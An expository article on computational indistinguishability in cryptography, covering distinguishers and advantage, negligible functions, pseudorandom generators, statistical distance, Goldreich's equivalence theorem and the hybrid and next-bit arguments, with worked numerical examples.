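# Computational indistinguishability and the limits of efficient testers

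## What an efficient test is

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no algorithm with a feasible amount of computing time can tell from a sample which source produced it. The sources may still differ a great deal, and an observer with unlimited time might separate them almost without error. Cryptographers use this relation to define secure ciphers. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, use it to decide when an imitation that takes little computation to produce can replace truly random bits.

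### A source with a fault in it

The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) contains a program that draws eight random bits, overwrites the second one with 0 and outputs the result. A test for this fault outputs 1 if the second bit is 0. It outputs 1 on every string from the program and on half of truly random strings, so the gap between the two probabilities is 1/2. If the test instead takes twenty strings and outputs 1 only when the second bit of every string is 0, truly random strings pass with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and the gap grows to 1 − 2^−20.

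An algorithm of this kind, which receives a sample and outputs 0 or 1, is a *distinguisher*, or simply a test. The gap is its *advantage*. For a test D and two sources X and Y,

advantage of D = | Pr(D(x) = 1) − Pr(D(y) = 1) |,

where x comes from X and y from Y. The absolute value is there because a test that outputs 1 more often on the "wrong" source is just as useful (swap its answers). With no limit on computing time, the largest advantage any test can reach is the *statistical distance* between the sources.

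Faults can be much harder to spot than a constant bit. Another of the lecture's programs outputs random eight-bit strings in which at least two of bits 1, 3 and 6 equal 1. No bit is constant, but ones are a little too common. A test that outputs 1 when the strings average more than 4.5 ones has an advantage of about 0.215 on one string, 0.751 on twenty and 0.998 on two hundred. A less crude test, which outputs the majority of bits 1, 3 and 6, has an advantage of 1/2 on a single string. A low advantage for one test is therefore weak evidence about how well a different test would do.

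Both approaches fail on a third program. Each of its bits is 1 exactly half the time, and every pair of positions shows all four combinations equally often, so counting single bits or pairs cannot distinguish its output from random bits. But bits 2, 3 and 6 always contain an even number of ones, so a test that adds those three bits modulo 2 has advantage 1/2. Someone who did not know which bits to add could find them from a batch of samples by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. A program can therefore pass a fixed list of statistical checks and still fail another feasible test, so the definition has to cover every test that anyone could feasibly run.

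### Efficient tests and negligible advantages

"Feasibly" usually means in polynomial time, as Vadhan sets out in *Computational Complexity*. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time on inputs of length k is at most a constant times some fixed power of k. Schoolbook multiplication of two k-bit numbers takes about k² steps, so it is efficient. Trial division can take 2^(k/2) steps to find a factor of a k-bit number, which is 2^100 steps at k = 200, so it is not efficient. Some polynomial-time algorithms are slow in practice, but the criterion is attractive because it seems to give the same answer whatever computing technology people use.

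Polynomial growth has to be measured against a quantity that increases. A single source of eight-bit strings has no such quantity, and any test of it amounts to a table with 256 entries. The theory therefore uses a sequence of distributions X_1, X_2, X_3, ..., which Lin and He (2024) call an ensemble in *Computational Indistinguishability*. The index k is the *security parameter*, often a key length. The faulty program above becomes an ensemble if X_k is a random k-bit string with its second bit set to 0.

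Two models of an efficient test are in common use. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, used a *probabilistic polynomial-time* algorithm, which is a single program that handles all values of k and may toss coins as it runs. A *non-uniform* test may use a different program for each k, as long as the program's size and running time are bounded by a polynomial in k. This is equivalent to a family of Boolean circuits with polynomially many gates, which Blum and Micali (1984) used in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*. It is also equivalent to a single program that receives a polynomial-length advice string for each k, with no limit on the time spent computing the advice. Lin and He motivate this model with an attacker who already has a list of known messages and their encryptions. Non-uniform tests can do everything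 probabilistic polynomial-time tests can, so resisting them is the stronger property.

The advantage also needs a threshold. Zero would be too strict, since a test can always guess a secret key by luck. A function ε is *negligible* if for every c > 0 there is a point beyond which ε(k) < 1/k^c. For example, 2^−k and 2^−√k are negligible, but 1/k^10 is not. The definition uses polynomials because a test can be repeated. Someone with a test of advantage 1/k^10 can run it on somewhat more than k^20 samples, which is still a polynomial number, and count the answers to raise the advantage close to 1. An advantage of 2^−k stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

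The definitions so far describe only what happens once keys are long enough, and the length needed can be large. Lin and He list k^100 · 2^−k among their examples of negligible functions. At k = 128 it equals 2^572, which is useless as a bound on a probability, and it drops below 1 only near k = 1,000. Vadhan therefore separates *asymptotic* security, the kind described so far, from *concrete* security, which fixes a key length, a running time and a largest permitted advantage. An attack can also look stronger asymptotically than it is at a fixed key length. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concerns a new quantum attack on lattice problems. The computation it needs grows far more slowly with key size than anyone had expected, but against the current US standards built on those problems, it still needs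 vastly more computation than the attacks already known.

### The definition in full

Let X and Y be two ensembles in which X_k and Y_k produce strings of the same length, some polynomial in k. X and Y are *computationally indistinguishable* if for every non-uniform probabilistic polynomial-time test D there is a negligible function ε such that, for every k,

| Pr(D(1^k, x) = 1) − Pr(D(1^k, y) = 1) | ≤ ε(k),

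where x comes from X_k and y from Y_k, and the probabilities also run over D's own coin tosses. The expression 1^k stands for a string of k ones. It gives the test the value of k and guarantees an input long enough to allow it polynomial time in k.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test, given one string, outputs 1 with nearly the same probability whichever source the string came from. The difference between the two probabilities, called the test's advantage, must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows. The negligible function may depend on the test, so a test with a larger polynomial budget may have a larger advantage, as long as that advantage is also negligible. The test's designer may know exactly how both sources work, but not the random choices that produced the particular sample.

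Random k-bit strings and random k-bit strings with every bit flipped have the same distribution, so every test has advantage 0. A test that outputs 1 only on the all-ones string distinguishes random strings from the constant string of k ones with advantage 1 − 2^−k. The source whose second bit is always 0 can be distinguished from random strings with a constant advantage of 1/2. These simple cases need no theory, but the definition is useful for pairs of sources that differ in ways no efficient test detects. Building such a pair requires a problem that is hard to solve.

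### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

The standard form of hardness is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* illustrates it with two primes. Multiplying 6,547 by 7,079 to get 46,346,213 is a few minutes' work on paper, while recovering the primes from the product is much more laborious, and for large enough primes nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. Formally, a function f that runs in polynomial time is one-way if, for every efficient algorithm A, the probability that A, given f(x) for a random k-bit x, finds some input that f maps to the same value is negligible in k. (A technical condition keeps f from shrinking its input too drastically.)

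The word "random" matters most here, because a problem can be hard in the sense that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, even if those inputs are so rare that nobody ever encounters one. Cryptography needs hard instances on demand, and a one-way function supplies them. Anyone who picks a random x and computes f(x) has created a puzzle to which they already know a solution.

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient deterministic algorithm G that stretches a random k-bit seed into a longer string, such that the outputs of G and truly random strings of the same length are computationally indistinguishable. Without the stretching the definition would be trivial, since G could just copy its seed. With it, the output can never be truly random. The Ottawa lecture's example turns three bits into four. There are eight seeds and sixteen four-bit strings, so at least half of the strings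 never occur as outputs. A test that lists all the outputs and checks whether its sample is among them has an advantage of at least 1/2. For a seed of 1,024 bits the same test would have to search 2^1024 possibilities, and the hope is that no other test does much better in feasible time. (A *pseudorandom function* extends the idea to testers that may ask for values at inputs of their choice.)

### Proof by reduction

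To show that a construction is secure, cryptographers use an argument called a *reduction*. They assume that some efficient test has a non-negligible advantage against the construction, then turn that test into an efficient algorithm for a problem they believe to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such test can exist.

Lin and He give a very short proof that efficient processing cannot reveal a difference that efficient tests could not already find in the raw data. Suppose X and Y are computationally indistinguishable, and let M be any efficient procedure applied to the samples. Then M(X) and M(Y) are also computationally indistinguishable. If a test A could distinguish M(X) from M(Y), a new test B could take a raw sample u, compute M(u), run A on the result and output A's answer. B is efficient because M and A are, and it distinguishes X from Y with exactly the advantage A has on M(X) and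 M(Y), which contradicts the assumption.

A more useful case is encryption, where two people share a short seed s and the sender encrypts a message m by adding G(s) to it bit by bit modulo 2. Suppose a test D separates encryptions of one message from encryptions of another with advantage δ. If the sender had added truly random bits instead, both ciphertexts would be uniformly random strings and D would have no advantage. So for at least one of the two messages, D must separate the real ciphertext from a random string with advantage at least δ/2. We can then test a string z of unknown origin by adding that message to it and running D on the sum, which is a genuine ciphertext if z came from the generator and a random string if z was random. This test has advantage at least δ/2 against G. Therefore, if no efficient test has advantage greater than ε against G, no efficient test can separate encryptions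 of two messages with advantage greater than 2ε.

Much longer reductions connect the basic objects to one another. The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* reported in 1992 that if secure pseudorandom generators, one-way functions or secure private-key ciphers exist, then all three do. The proof that a one-way function yields a generator converts any efficient test that breaks the generator into an efficient algorithm that inverts the function. Vadhan warns that the general construction is too slow for practical use and treats it as evidence of what is possible in principle.

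The vocabulary goes back to 1982, when Goldwasser and Micali, in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted encryption good enough for card games over the telephone, where a leak of one card's colour could ruin the game. A function that is hard to invert does not guarantee this, because one bit of the input may be easy to compute even when the whole input is not. They required that an adversary holding the ciphertext be unable to guess any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message noticeably better than by always naming the likelier answer, and they called the improvement over that baseline an "ε advantage". Blum and Micali presented their generator the same year and required that no efficient algorithm, given the output so far, could guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. They showed that any algorithm that could do so would yield an efficient algorithm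 for discrete logarithms, the problem of recovering x from g^x modulo a prime. Yao (1982) studied information "that can be accessed through a feasible computation" and proved, as Blum and Micali recount, that a source passes the next-bit test exactly when it passes every efficient test. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had earlier measured the randomness of a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which is a property of the string alone. Blum and Micali made randomness depend on the observer's resources, and explained the change with a coin. Someone who bets while a fair coin spins in the air wins half the time, even with a pocket calculator, but a computer that could photograph the coin and calculate its motion might win 51 percent of the bets.

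### Why every known generator rests on an assumption

Nobody has proved that a pseudorandom generator secure against all efficient tests exists. A proof would show that P and NP are different, which would settle the best-known open question in computer science. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, describes P as the set of problems a computer can solve efficiently and NP as the set of problems whose answers it can check efficiently, and notes that no one knows for sure whether the two are equal. The question of whether some seed makes G output a given string belongs to NP, because anyone who holds the right seed can confirm it by running G once. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could answer that question without the seed. The otherwise infeasible test that searches through all outputs would then run in polynomial time with its advantage of at least 1/2, and no generator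 would be secure.

Most experts expect that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 percent on 24 November 2026. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The refuted hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the consequences are limited because the new algorithm is still very far from polynomial time and gives nothing new for other NP problems such as Subset Sum, one of Vadhan's candidates for a one-way function. Even if P were proved equal to NP, ciphers might remain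 secure in practice for a while. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice", since a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.

A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself show that pseudorandom generators exist. It would show that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of some NP problem, but those instances might be rare and hard to find. A one-way function has to be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. Whether the weaker kind of hardness implies the stronger is an open problem.

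## Statistical difference and what a bounded test can see

Nobody has proved that a generator's output looks random to every efficient test, but the statistical distance between that output and true randomness is easy to bound. The definition as the largest advantage of any test, however slow, is awkward to calculate with, because it ranges over every possible test. *Average hardness of SIVP for module lattices of fixed rank* (2025), a paper on lattice cryptography, also gives a formula that needs only the probabilities of the individual outcomes:

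distance between X and Y = ½ · Σ | Pr(X = z) − Pr(Y = z) |, summed over all outcomes z.

### Why the two definitions agree

A loaded die lands on six with probability 1/4 and on each other face with probability 3/20. These probabilities differ from a fair die's by 1/12 on six and by 1/60 on each of the other five faces. The differences add up to 1/6, and the statistical difference between the dice is half of that, 1/12. The test that outputs 1 only on a six also has advantage 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

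The largest advantage any test can achieve always equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities under X and Y. Let S be the set of outcomes that are more likely under X than under Y, and let a test output 1 exactly on S. Its advantage is the total amount by which X exceeds Y on S. Both lists of probabilities add up to 1, so Y must exceed X by the same amount outside S. The sum of absolute differences counts this amount twice, so half the sum equals the test's advantage. No other deterministic test does better, because dropping an outcome from S removes a positive term and adding one from outside S adds a term that is negative or zero. Randomised tests can't do better either, since each is an average of deterministic ones.

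Statistical distance also limits how well anyone can guess which distribution a sample came from. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two dice is rolled, the best guess from a single roll is right with probability ½ + ½ · 1/12, or about 54 percent. Processing the sample cannot increase the distance, for the same reason that efficient processing cannot help an efficient test.

### A generator that doubles its seed

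Let G stretch a 128-bit seed into 256 bits. Since there are 2^128 seeds, G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A test that outputs 1 exactly when its sample is an output of G always outputs 1 on the generator, but does so on truly random strings with probability at most 2^−128. The statistical distance is therefore at least 1 − 2^−128, close to the maximum of 1. For a k-bit seed and an m-bit output, the bound is 1 − 2^(k−m), as in the University of Ottawa's complexity lecture notes, *CSI 5138* (2023). This bound depends only on the two lengths, so it holds for every G with those lengths.

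The obvious way to run this test is to compute G on every seed and compare each output with the sample. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. At 10^18 trials a second, trying them all takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

A real generator of this size comes from AES, the standard cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks under a secret key. Encrypting the numbers 0 and 1 under the same random 128-bit key gives 256 bits. Nasr and Carlini report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the best attacks on the full cipher are only about four times faster than exhaustive search, so they would still take more than 10^12 years. Their own attack, which a language model discovered autonomously, applies to a version with seven of the ten rounds and still takes at least 2^89 steps.

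Fast tests can nevertheless detect some difference. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, pass the 256 bits through MD5, an old function for computing short fingerprints of files, and output the first bit of the result. This test makes no use of how AES works, yet its advantage is almost certainly above 2^−80, while guessing a single key gives only about 2^−128. If the output bit for each of the 2^128 keys behaves like a fair coin toss, the number of ones will typically differ from half the total by around 2^63, which is a bias of 2^−65. The bias over truly random strings is far smaller because there are so many more of them.

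### Identical, close, and far apart but alike

A test can fail to distinguish two sources because they have the same distribution, which means their statistical distance is 0. This is true of the encryptions of two different messages of equal length under a one-time pad of truly random bits.

A test can also fail because the two sources are extremely close. If we replace AES with a random permutation P of the 2^128 blocks and output P(0) followed by P(1), the two halves can never be equal, because a permutation sends different inputs to different outputs. All 256-bit strings with unequal halves are equally likely. A uniformly random string has equal halves with probability 2^−128, so the distance between the two sources is exactly 2^−128. Comparing the halves is the best possible test and takes almost no time, so more computation would not help.

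At the other end of the scale, the AES output's distance from uniform is at least 1 − 2^−128, so an observer with unlimited time could almost always tell the two apart. The only obstacle is the amount of computation the test requires. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026), a review, treats computational indistinguishability as a weaker property than statistical closeness, because a negligible statistical distance guarantees indistinguishability, but sources can be indistinguishable without being statistically close.

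### What more samples can do

A small statistical difference often becomes easy to detect with more samples. For example, a single toss distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time with an advantage of only 0.01. Over 40,000 tosses, the expected numbers of heads are 20,000 and 20,400, while the count typically varies by about 100 due to chance. An observer who guesses that the coin is biased when the count exceeds 20,200 will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

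In general, a test with advantage δ needs on the order of 1/δ² samples. Over n samples the expected number of 1s differs by nδ between the two sources, chance moves the count by something like √n, and nδ catches up with √n when n reaches 1/δ². (Bounds on detecting machine-written text use the same arithmetic.)

Sometimes far fewer samples are enough. If one coin never lands heads and the other does so 1 percent of the time, the advantage on one toss is again 0.01, but a single head settles the matter and a few hundred tosses will usually produce one. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that when both sources are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/h², where h² is the Hellinger divergence:

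h² = 1 − Σ √( Pr(X = z) · Pr(Y = z) ).

1/h² is about 20,000 for the 50 and 51 percent coins and about 200 for the 0 and 1 percent coins. The number of samples needed is always between the order of 1/δ and 1/δ², where δ is the statistical distance. The main result of Pensia and colleagues covers the harder case in which one source is much more likely than the other beforehand, where the older formula can overstate this number.

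An efficient observer of the AES generator already has enough data, since one 256-bit string contains nearly all the information that an unlimited observer could use. The efficient observer could run the MD5 test on many strings, each made with a fresh key, but with an advantage of 2^−65, it would need about 2^130 of them, which is more work than trying all 2^128 keys on a single string. Asymptotically, if efficient algorithms can sample both sources and no efficient test can distinguish them from one sample, the hybrid argument proves that a polynomial number of samples doesn't help either.

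### Security with a fixed budget

Two sources are *(t, ε)-indistinguishable* if every test that runs in time at most t has advantage at most ε. The Ottawa notes use circuit size instead of running time. This concrete definition of security gives numbers for a particular key length, which the asymptotic definition does not. But it depends on what counts as one step of computation, and it does not show what happens with a slightly larger t or a longer key. Vadhan notes that almost all asymptotic results have a concrete interpretation, although researchers often have not optimised them for it.

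The size and advantage bounds are hard to choose because key guessing can understate the advantage that a test of a given size can reach. AES is not (2^60, 2^−40)-indistinguishable from a random permutation, even though trying 2^60 of the 2^128 AES keys gives an advantage of only about 2^−68. *Time space tradeoffs for attacks against one-way functions and PRGs*, by De, Trevisan and Tulsiani, shows that there is a test that looks at two AES outputs, consults a precomputed table of 2^49 entries twice, performs three more basic operations and reaches an advantage of at least 2^−40. Written as a circuit with the table built in, the test has size 2^56, which is within the 2^60 limit.

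De and his colleagues prove that for every generator with an n-bit seed, not only AES, a fast test with a table of about ε² · 2^n entries reaches advantage ε. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For some generators, if a test can use the generator only by running it on chosen seeds, the table size times the number of runs must be at least about ε² · 2^n.

None of this endangers anyone's data, because the count leaves out the work of filling the table. Bernstein and Lange make the same point with their MD5 test. Appending a fixed string to the AES output before computing the fingerprint changes which keys get a 0 and which get a 1, so some strings give a larger bias than others. By their formula, a string of about 740 bits should exist that raises the advantage to 2^−60, but finding it by trial would take around 10^222 attempts. The usual concrete definition counts only the running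 time of the finished test, which would be short.

They conclude that the standard definitions give a wrong estimate of what an attacker can do, and that "users have nothing to worry about" from the attacks themselves. They recommend measuring a test's resources as chip area multiplied by time, so that a huge table counts as a large resource even if the test reads only two entries. They also recommend counting only tests that someone could feasibly construct. The dispute matters particularly for non-uniform tests, because their definition sets no limit on the time spent preparing the advice.

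It is hard to compare a slow test that has a large advantage with a fast test that has a tiny one. Cryptographers express the strength of a scheme as a single number of bits, where b bits means that an attack takes about 2^b steps. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* defines that number as the work needed to demonstrate that an advantage exists, and relates it to Hellinger distance. By this measure, the MD5 test is no better than guessing keys, even though its advantage is 2^−65 and the advantage from guessing one key is only 2^−128. A guessed key almost never matches a random string, so one match is strong evidence, and about 2^128 guesses are enough to demonstrate the difference. The MD5 test needs about 2^130 runs because its output is close to a fair coin toss on both sources.

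### Goldreich's equivalence

Some pairs of sources are statistically far apart but look alike to every small circuit, if the sources need not be efficient to sample. Suppose a collection of 2^(k/2) strings is chosen at random from the 2^k strings of length k, and a source outputs a uniformly random member of that collection. Its distance from uniform is 1 − 2^(−k/2). Any given small circuit will almost certainly accept about the same fraction of the collection as of all strings, and there are few enough small circuits that this holds for all of them at once for some collection. This counting argument needs no unproved assumption, but it gives no efficient way to sample from the collection.

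Goldreich (1990) proved in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two efficiently samplable sources that are statistically different but computationally indistinguishable. Two sources are "statistically different" here if, for some constant c, the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities exceeds 1/k^c for all large k.

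The seed-counting example gives one direction, because a generator's output and uniformly random strings are such a pair. For the other direction, Goldreich starts with any such pair X and Y and builds a generator from it.

He first replaces each sample with a list of k^(2c+1) independent samples from the same source. That is k times the square of k^c, which is enough for an unlimited observer to distinguish the two kinds of list almost perfectly. Efficient tests still cannot tell them apart.

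Next he attaches a label to the list. A source F outputs, with equal probability, either a list from X labeled 0 or a list from Y labeled 1. A second source D chooses the list in the same way but labels it with an independent random bit. No efficient test can distinguish F from D, since doing so would require detecting whether the label matches the list. Yet D has nearly one bit more *entropy*, the standard measure of how much randomness a source contains, because in F the list almost completely determines the label. F therefore looks more random to efficient tests than it is, a property that Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby had named false entropy.

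The last step, which Goldreich takes from their work, turns false entropy into a generator. Suppose that sampling F uses t random bits and that F has entropy e, so on average t − e of the bits used remain undetermined by the output. Take m independent samples of F and use a random hash function to extract nearly all of those m(t − e) leftover bits. An efficient test cannot distinguish the samples and extracted bits from m samples of D followed by m(t − e) truly random bits. Since D has more entropy than F, the latter have more than mt bits of entropy in total, while producing the former took only mt random bits (the hash function's own random bits appear on both sides and cancel). For large m this surplus outweighs the small losses in extraction, and a final round of hashing gives a string that is longer than the seed and that efficient tests cannot distinguish from random.

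The theorem shows that the existence of pseudorandom generators is a minimal assumption. If they do not exist, then for every pair of efficiently samplable sources that differ statistically in Goldreich's sense, some efficient test has a non-negligible advantage, at least for infinitely many values of the security parameter.

### What would happen if P equalled NP

If P equalled NP, no secure generator would exist, so by Goldreich's theorem no such pair would either. A direct proof also describes the test that would tell X and Y apart. The best test compares the probability of a sample z under X with its probability under Y. An efficient sampler turns a sequence of coin tosses into a string, so the probability of z is the fraction of coin sequences that produce z. Counting those sequences exactly may be harder than solving NP problems. But an algorithm that could get answers to NP questions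 could estimate the count closely, which is enough when X and Y differ noticeably.

Kurosawa and Watanabe (1992) make this connection exact in *Computational and statistical indistinguishabilities*, proving that two efficiently samplable sources are statistically indistinguishable if and only if no polynomial-size circuits with access to answers to NP questions can tell them apart. If P equalled NP, ordinary circuits could compute those answers, and every non-negligible statistical difference between such sources could be detected by some efficient non-uniform test. The collections from the counting argument would still fool small circuits, because that argument does not depend on whether P equals NP.

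How well an efficient test can distinguish the outputs of two quantum algorithms can depend on whether those outputs are b
strings or quantum states. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which every algorithm can consult a particular oracle, a device that answers certain queries in one step. In that world, if two quantum algorithms output bit strings, a classical polynomial-time test can distinguish them with an advantage equal to their statistical distance, up to an error of 2^−λ for security parameter λ. If they output quantum states, the outputs can be far apart even though no efficient test can distinguish them.

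## The hybrid argument

Cryptographers use the *hybrid argument* to rule out a test that fails on one sample but succeeds on a thousand, or a generator that safely adds one bit to its seed but becomes unsafe when run a million times. The argument changes one source into another through a chain of small steps and bounds how much each step can help a test distinguish them. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) credits it to Goldwasser and Micali.

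### From the whole chain to a single step

Let H_0, H_1, ..., H_t be a chain of sources in which H_0 is X and H_t is Y. The sources in between are the *hybrids*. Take any test D, and let p_i be the probability that D outputs 1 on a sample from H_i. The difference between the two ends is a telescoping sum, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

p_0 − p_t = (p_0 − p_1) + (p_1 − p_2) + ... + (p_(t−1) − p_t).

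By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

|p_0 − p_t| ≤ |p_0 − p_1| + |p_1 − p_2| + ... + |p_(t−1) − p_t|.

If D has advantage ε between X and Y, the t terms on the right add up to at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/t or more. For example, suppose t = 3 and D outputs 1 with probabilities 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.56 along the chain. The first and last probabilities differ by 0.06, so at least one step must have a gap of 0.02 or more. Here, the last step has a gap of 0.05.

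In a security proof, we choose the hybrids so that neighbours H_i and H_(i+1) differ in only one component, which comes from a source P in H_i and from a source Q in H_(i+1). We already assume that P and Q are computationally indistinguishable. An attacker who receives a string z from P or Q can generate all the other components, put z in the remaining position and run D on the result. For at least one i, this distinguishes P from Q with advantage at least ε/t.

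The attacker still needs the number of the right step, which may change with the security parameter k. A non-uniform attacker can receive this number as advice. An attacker without advice picks i at random from 0 to t − 1. If z comes from P, it outputs 1 with probability equal to the average of p_0, ..., p_(t−1). If z comes from Q, the probability is the average of p_1, ..., p_t. The two averages share all their terms except p_0 and p_t, so they differ by (p_0 − p_t)/t, and the attacker's advantage is ε/t. The lecture notes *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* prove security this way, without the triangle inequality.

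### Many samples

Suppose no efficient test can distinguish one sample of X from one sample of Y, and that efficient algorithms can sample both sources. Then no efficient test can distinguish m samples of X from m samples of Y, for any m bounded by a polynomial in k.

Let H_i be a list of m independent samples, the first i from Y and the rest from X. H_0 contains only samples of X, and H_m only samples of Y. H_i and H_(i+1) differ only in entry i + 1, which comes from X in H_i and from Y in H_(i+1). Suppose a test D distinguishes H_0 from H_m with advantage ε. An attacker who receives a single sample z picks i at random, draws i samples of Y and m − i − 1 samples of X, puts z between them and runs D. The list is a sample of H_i if z came from X and a sample of H_(i+1) if z came from Y, so the attacker has advantage ε/m on one sample. If ε were non-negligible, ε/m would be too, which contradicts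 the assumption.

The theorem requires efficient sampling because the attacker has to draw m − 1 samples. A non-uniform attacker doesn't need efficient sampling, because some choice of i and the other m − 1 samples gives D at least its average advantage, and the attacker can receive that choice as advice.

The theorem can fail against tests without advice when the source is hard to sample. Goldreich and Meyer, in *Computational Indistinguishability - Algorithms vs. Circuits*, showed that a source can have a tiny number of possible outputs and still look uniform to every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm that sees one sample. Suppose such a source has k possible outputs, each k bits long. Two samples are then equal with probability at least 1/k, while two uniformly random k-bit strings are equal with probability 2^−k. A test can therefore distinguish the source from uniform by comparing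 two samples.

Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability: A Sample Hierarchy*, proved that such a jump can occur at any polynomial number of samples m. For each m, they construct a source that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish from uniform with m samples but can with m + 1. The source outputs points (x, q(x)) on the graph of one fixed polynomial q of degree m, over a finite field with 2^k elements, where q is chosen so that q(0) lies in a particular half of the field. A test with m + 1 points can reconstruct q and check that q(0) lies in that half. If the points are random pairs instead, the reconstructed value lies there with probability only 1/2.

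With only m points, many polynomials of degree m remain possible. Almost every q defeats any given program that sees m samples, so for each k the construction uses a q that defeats the first k programs in a list of all programs. Every program is among the first k once k is large enough. By the many-samples theorem, no efficient algorithm can sample the resulting source.

Even where the theorem applies, its bound can greatly overestimate a test's advantage. For coins that land heads 50 and 51 percent of the time, the bound is 0.01 · m, which reaches 1 after 100 tosses, but a reliable test needs on the order of 10,000. Marcussen and colleagues determine, up to a constant factor, how many samples efficient tests need for every pair of sources X and Y. The number is proportional to 1/h², where h² is the smallest Hellinger divergence between any X′ and Y′ that small circuits cannot distinguish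 from X and Y, respectively. If X is the output of a secure generator and Y is uniform, X′ and Y′ can both be uniform, so h² is 0 and no polynomial number of samples is enough.

### Stretching a generator

A generator that adds one bit to its seed saves only one random bit. A long output is much more useful, because any efficient randomised algorithm can use it in place of coin tosses with no noticeable change in behaviour, as Goldreich explains in his primer *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008). With a generator that stretches k bits to k², an algorithm that needs a million random bits can run on a thousand-bit seed.

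A pseudorandom generator that adds one bit to its seed can be used to build one that adds any polynomial number of bits. Goldreich wrote up the proof, which he and Micali had found in 1984, in *Increasing the Expansion of Pseudorandom Generators* (1996). Let G_1 be a generator that stretches k bits to k + 1. The longer generator G runs G_1 m times, starting from its own seed. Each time, it outputs the first of the k + 1 bits and uses the other k as the next seed. For instance, if G_1 maps 101 to 0110, G outputs 0 and continues from 110. If G_1 maps 110 to 1011, G then outputs 1 and continues from 011.

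Let H_i consist of i truly random bits followed by the first m − i bits that G produces from a fresh random seed. H_0 is the output of G, and H_m is a random m-bit string. The neighbours H_i and H_(i+1) differ only in how bit i + 1 and the k-bit seed for the later bits are generated. In H_i, these k + 1 bits are the output of G_1 on a random seed, while in H_(i+1) they are truly random.

Suppose a test D distinguishes G's output from random strings with advantage ε. An attacker who receives k + 1 bits, either from G_1 or truly random, picks i at random and writes down i random bits. The attacker then appends the first of the k + 1 bits received, uses the other k as a seed to generate the remaining m − i − 1 bits, and runs D on the whole string. This distinguishes the output of G_1 from random with advantage ε/m. So if G_1 is secure, G is too.

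The proof has to replace bits from the front. In the real output, the last bit comes from a seed that G computed from earlier seeds, which also determined the earlier output bits. If we replaced the last bit first, an attacker who holds only a string z from G_1 could not produce earlier bits that match z. Working from the front avoids this problem because once the first k + 1 bits are random, the next seed is random and unrelated to them.

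### Predicting the next bit

A source of m-bit strings z_1 z_2 ... z_m is *next-bit unpredictable* if, for every position i, no efficient algorithm given z_1, ..., z_(i−1) can output z_i with probability noticeably above 1/2. By Yao's theorem, a source has this property if and only if no efficient test can distinguish its output from random strings. The theorem is useful because it is often easier to design an unpredictable source than to prove directly that its output looks random, as Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2013) explain in *On Beating the Hybrid Argument*.

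In one direction, if an algorithm predicts bit i with probability 1/2 + δ, a test can run it on the first i − 1 bits and output 1 if the prediction is right. On random strings the prediction is right half the time, so the test has advantage δ.

For the other direction, suppose that a test D outputs 1 on the source with probability ε higher than on random strings. (If the probability is lower, we swap D's answers.) Let H_i consist of the first i bits of an m-bit string from the source, followed by m − i random bits, and let p_i be the probability that D outputs 1 on H_i. H_0 is random and H_m is the source, so the m differences p_i − p_(i−1) add up to ε, and at least one of them is at least ε/m.

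The predictor for bit i receives z_1, ..., z_(i−1). It appends a random guess b for the next bit, fills the remaining positions with random bits and runs D. The predictor outputs b if D outputs 1, and the opposite of b otherwise.

To calculate how often this is right, let a be the probability that D outputs 1 when b is correct, and w the probability that it outputs 1 when b is wrong. The guess is correct half the time, so

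Pr(the prediction is right) = ½ · a + ½ · (1 − w) = ½ + (a − w)/2.

When b is correct, D's input is a sample of H_i, so p_i = a. A random b gives a sample of H_(i−1), so p_(i−1) = (a + w)/2. Subtracting gives p_i − p_(i−1) = (a − w)/2. The predictor is therefore right with probability ½ + p_i − p_(i−1), which is at least ½ + ε/m.

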